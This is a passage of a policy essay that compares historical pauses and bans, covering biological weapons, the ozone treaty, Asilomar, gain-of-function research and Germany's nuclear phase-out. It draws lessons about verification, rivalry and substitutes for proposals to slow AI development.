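The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal system for checking compliance. In 2001 the United States withdrew its support for a draft system, partly because it thought inspections would create a false impression that such a ban could be verified, according to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*. Diplomats were still arguing about verification in Geneva in August 2026. But CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) fairly argues that the convention played a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread,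 which many people had feared would happen.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) made cheap refrigerators, air conditioning and aerosol cans possible, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first it required only partial cuts, but its members tightened it repeatedly as the science and the alternatives improved, until it covered nearly 100 chemicals and required countries to stop making most of them.

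The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries more time to phase out CFCs. The Multilateral Fund's *The challenge* gives their timetable: a freeze in 1999, a 50% cut by 2005 and an end to production by 2010. Richer countries paid much of the poorer countries' costs through the fund. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. The treaty now has 198 parties, and they have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. Most countries met most of their targets well ahead of schedule.

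*Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* lists several explanations for this success: a manageable number of sources, profitable alternatives, financial help, and the members' willingness to revise the rules. The alternatives were probably decisive, because a chemical company that stopped selling CFCs could sell the replacement to the same customers.

Some producers broke the ban anyway, and emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, rose by about 30% in the early to mid-2010s. Scientists detected the rise in air samples, without entering a factory, and reported it in 2018. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* attributes around 60% of the CFC-11 increase to eastern China. CFC-11 emissions fell again after the discovery.

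IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) projects that the ozone layer will recover by 2066. CFCs also warm the climate, and the institute, which campaigns for the treaty, calculates that the treaty's fund has cut greenhouse gases for less than ten cents a tonne. That figure leaves out what companies and customers in richer countries paid.

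### The genetic engineering pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that they might create a new disease by accident. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. Nobody had the authority to enforce this, but scientists appear to have complied. Only a few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew each other, and they depended on the same journals and public funders.

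About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary care, riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and a few remained off limits. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed them from 1979 because the experiments had turned out to be much safer than people had feared.

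The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months and cost little, since there was no industry yet to lose money. The rules that followed were a greater burden. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make insulin in bacteria flew to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because it could not get access to a secure enough laboratory in the United States. A rival group used synthetic DNA, which the rules restricted less, and made human insulin first. American regulators approved the product in 1982.

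Asilomar dealt with accidents and mostly set aside deliberate misuse. The Soviet government had secretly ordered the military development of genetic engineering in 1971, according to Zilinskas, and in 1974 it issued a second order to speed up civilian biotechnology. A voluntary agreement among scientists who publish their work could not restrain a secret military programme.

### The virus research pause of 2014

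Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, often to find out how it might become more dangerous in nature. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and the United States, announced that they had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause ended up lasting a year. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and asked researchers already doing such work to pause.

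The government could easily identify which projects to check, because it funded them. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten, including five on MERS that researchers said were needed to develop treatments. Defining which research the pause covered was much harder. In 2016 the NIH decided that a project to build hybrid bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the pause, on condition that the researchers stop if a hybrid grew much better than the natural virus. Scientists and members of Congress later argued for years about whether the project was gain-of-function research.

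The US government lifted its pause on funding for gain-of-function research in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review for the riskiest proposals. Only a few projects went through that review in the following years, so research did not surge. Critics thought the review defined risky research too narrowly and let some of it avoid scrutiny. The pause had never applied to privately funded research or to other governments. In May 2025 President Trump again stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, pending a new policy.

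### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany had 17 nuclear reactors in March 2011, which produced more than a fifth of its electricity. Months earlier, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended their working lives. Within days of the accident at Fukushima, in Japan, the government ordered the seven oldest to shut down for three months. Those seven never restarted, nor did an eighth that was already out of service. In June parliament voted to close the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

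Merkel's decision to phase out nuclear power looked sudden, but it largely returned Germany to an existing plan. The country had had a strong anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s, and an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002. Compliance was easy to check because nobody can run a nuclear power station in secret.

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear exit cost €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They compared how power stations ran with how they would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal-fired electricity and imports replaced most of the lost power. An earlier version of their study estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year. They concluded that the exit made sense only if the government greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident. Germany also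 agreed to pay its power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

The deaths from the extra coal smoke attracted much less attention than Fukushima, because no one could say which patients it had killed. Deaths caused by a delay to AI would be even harder to count, since nobody can measure the output of research that never took place.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who had to stop | Commercial value | Ease of checking | Substitutes | Abrupt or gradual | Rebound |
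|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three governments | None | Easy in the atmosphere, hard underground | Few at first; underground tests after 1963 | Abrupt | Large |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | All members, but mainly two powers | None | Very hard | Nuclear weapons | Abrupt in the United States | Soviet work expanded in secret |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals, from 1987 | Eventually 198 parties, but fewer producers | High | Fairly easy, from air samples | Good and profitable | Gradual | Small and temporary |
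| Genetic engineering, 1974–75 | A small number of laboratories | Low then, very high later | Informal | Few | Abrupt | Rapid growth, under rules |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | 21 publicly funded projects | Low | Easy to find, hard to define | Safer virus research | Abrupt | Little |
| German nuclear power, 2011–23 | One government and four companies | High | Very easy | Coal, imports, renewables | Abrupt for eight reactors, gradual for nine | None |

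Whether restraint lasted depended more on rivalry than on pace, since gradual limits sometimes failed and not every abrupt stop led to a rebound. The two cases with the worst cheating or rebound were weapons contests between the superpowers, in which each side feared what the other might gain. In the ozone case, a factory that cheated could make money but not threaten any country's security, so other countries had no reason to resume producing CFCs in response.

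### Do societies often give up valuable technologies?

The best-known argument from precedent is by Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, objects to the belief that anything profitable will inevitably be built. Her argument has four main steps:

1. People do not build machines that are worthless to them. An AI that was likely to kill its makers would be worthless, so no economic force would push them to build it if they understood this.
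2. People also hold back technologies that are valuable, out of concern for safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning.
3. Economic pressure is often weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.
4. Restraint does not always need a treaty. Hardly any country pursues the genetic modification of people, although none has to fear inspectors, because scientists and the public disapprove of it.

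Grace thinks slowing AI is "probably" right, and she mainly wants people to stop dismissing the idea without examining it.

The first step is correct but does not help much, because AI companies expect their systems to be safe. The second has more evidence behind it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone gave up a large benefit because of harm that would fall mainly on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* reports three that its researchers have investigated:

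| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents served as warnings |
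| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 | Ethics committees face blame for harm they allow but not for harm caused by delay |

These are rough estimates, and the project looks only for cases of restraint, so it cannot show how common restraint is. Such cases are also easy to overlook, because a technology that nobody developed leaves few traces.

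A bigger problem is that the values in the table are mostly gains to society rather than to the people who made the decision. No company could have collected the trillions that geoengineering or faster vaccine trials might have saved. Very valuable technologies can therefore lack strong backers. With AI, the money goes to the developers. The $650 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026 is at least 65 times the yearly value that AI Impacts assigns to the nuclear power some countries gave up. Investment isn't the same as benefit, but the gap gives an idea of how much stronger the pressure to develop AI is.

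### Is AI too valuable and too contested?

No technology in either table was, like AI, at once very profitable, widely useful and contested between great powers. Critics of the argument go further and say that none of them matched AI on any of these features. That is not quite true, because CFCs were profitable and people used them almost everywhere, and nuclear weapons were at the centre of the Cold War.

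Rivalry between countries matters most. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI*, makes a case similar to Grace's, and the researcher Carl Shulman answered it in the comments. He thinks the American and Chinese governments could certainly stop their own companies if they believed that AI might overthrow them, but that a government would need to be much more convinced of the danger to stop while a rival continues. He compares an early American pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. He would support an agreement that bound both sides, and sees merit in unilateral cuts that leave enough weapons to deter an attack. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

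Barnett replied to Sharpe that the companies disagree about how large the risk is, rather than each gaining at the others' expense, because an AI that killed everyone would kill its developers too. If he is right, better evidence of danger could produce restraint without much enforcement, as Grace hopes. His argument is stronger for extinction than for military advantage, which one country can gain and another lose. The Soviet Union was seeking military advantage when it broke both the test moratorium and the biological weapons treaty.

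### What carries over to AI

The nuclear test moratorium is the closest precedent for a pause between rivals without inspectors, and most of its lessons apply to AI. A country could secretly prepare to resume development, choose when to do so, and gain months before its rival responded. Keeping scientists on standby, which Kennedy found difficult, would be easier at first because AI companies would still need most of their engineers to run and improve existing products. It would become harder if a halt lasted for years and people moved to other work. A country that planned to cheat would face the same difficulty unless it kept a secret team together.

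The 1963 treaty is both a model and a warning for limits on AI. Governments could ban the most visible activity, very large training runs, with less intrusive checks than a complete ban would need. But developers would then shift their effort to whatever remained legal, as weapons laboratories did when they moved their tests underground. The treaty was still worth having because it reduced the fallout from atmospheric tests, which was a major harm in itself. A ban on large training runs would have no such benefit if developers could reach the same capabilities by other means.

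Biological weapons work resembles research on better AI methods more than it resembles running data centres. A small team can do it, much of it also has peaceful uses, and an inspector may not be able to tell which purpose it serves. Large AI projects are easier to find because they need many chips, while bacteria reproduce by themselves. Current methods of checking AI agreements therefore offer more than the Biological Weapons Convention had. But a defector exposed the Soviet Biopreparat programme only 14 years after the convention took effect, and a secret AI project would have to be found much sooner because followers might catch up within a year. The case also suggests that a rival may not believe a country that stops openly. An American company that announced a pause could expect similar suspicion in Beijing unless Chinese experts could check it for themselves.

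Several features of the ozone treaty would be useful for AI: modest first limits that members can tighten, help for poorer countries, trade rules that favour members, and a small number of suppliers. But governments took 23 years after signing the treaty to end most CFC production, and they may not have that long with AI. AI also lacks a substitute as good as those for CFCs. Existing models and specialised systems could meet many people's needs, and developers could keep selling them, but they would not give a country the advantages it hoped to gain by building a much stronger system first.

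AI developers could borrow from Asilomar the idea of deciding in advance which precautions each kind of experiment needs, and of loosening the rules when evidence shows that the work is safe. Asilomar is also evidence against the fear that every pause becomes permanent. However, the biologists of 1974 could stop by agreeing among themselves, whereas AI researchers work for companies with investors, customers and competitors. The later virus pause was possible because one government paid for the research. Governments do not have that control through funding over frontier AI, and, as with the virus research, they would struggle to define which experiments make a model more capable.

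Germany's case is relevant to AI mainly as a lesson about domestic politics. The government reversed its policy within days of an accident on another continent, partly because a strong anti-nuclear movement and an earlier law were already in place. This gives supporters of an AI slowdown reason to think that having legislation ready before an accident would matter. The phase-out also proved hard to reverse. When Germany ran short of gas in 2022, the government kept its last three reactors open for only three and a half months longer.
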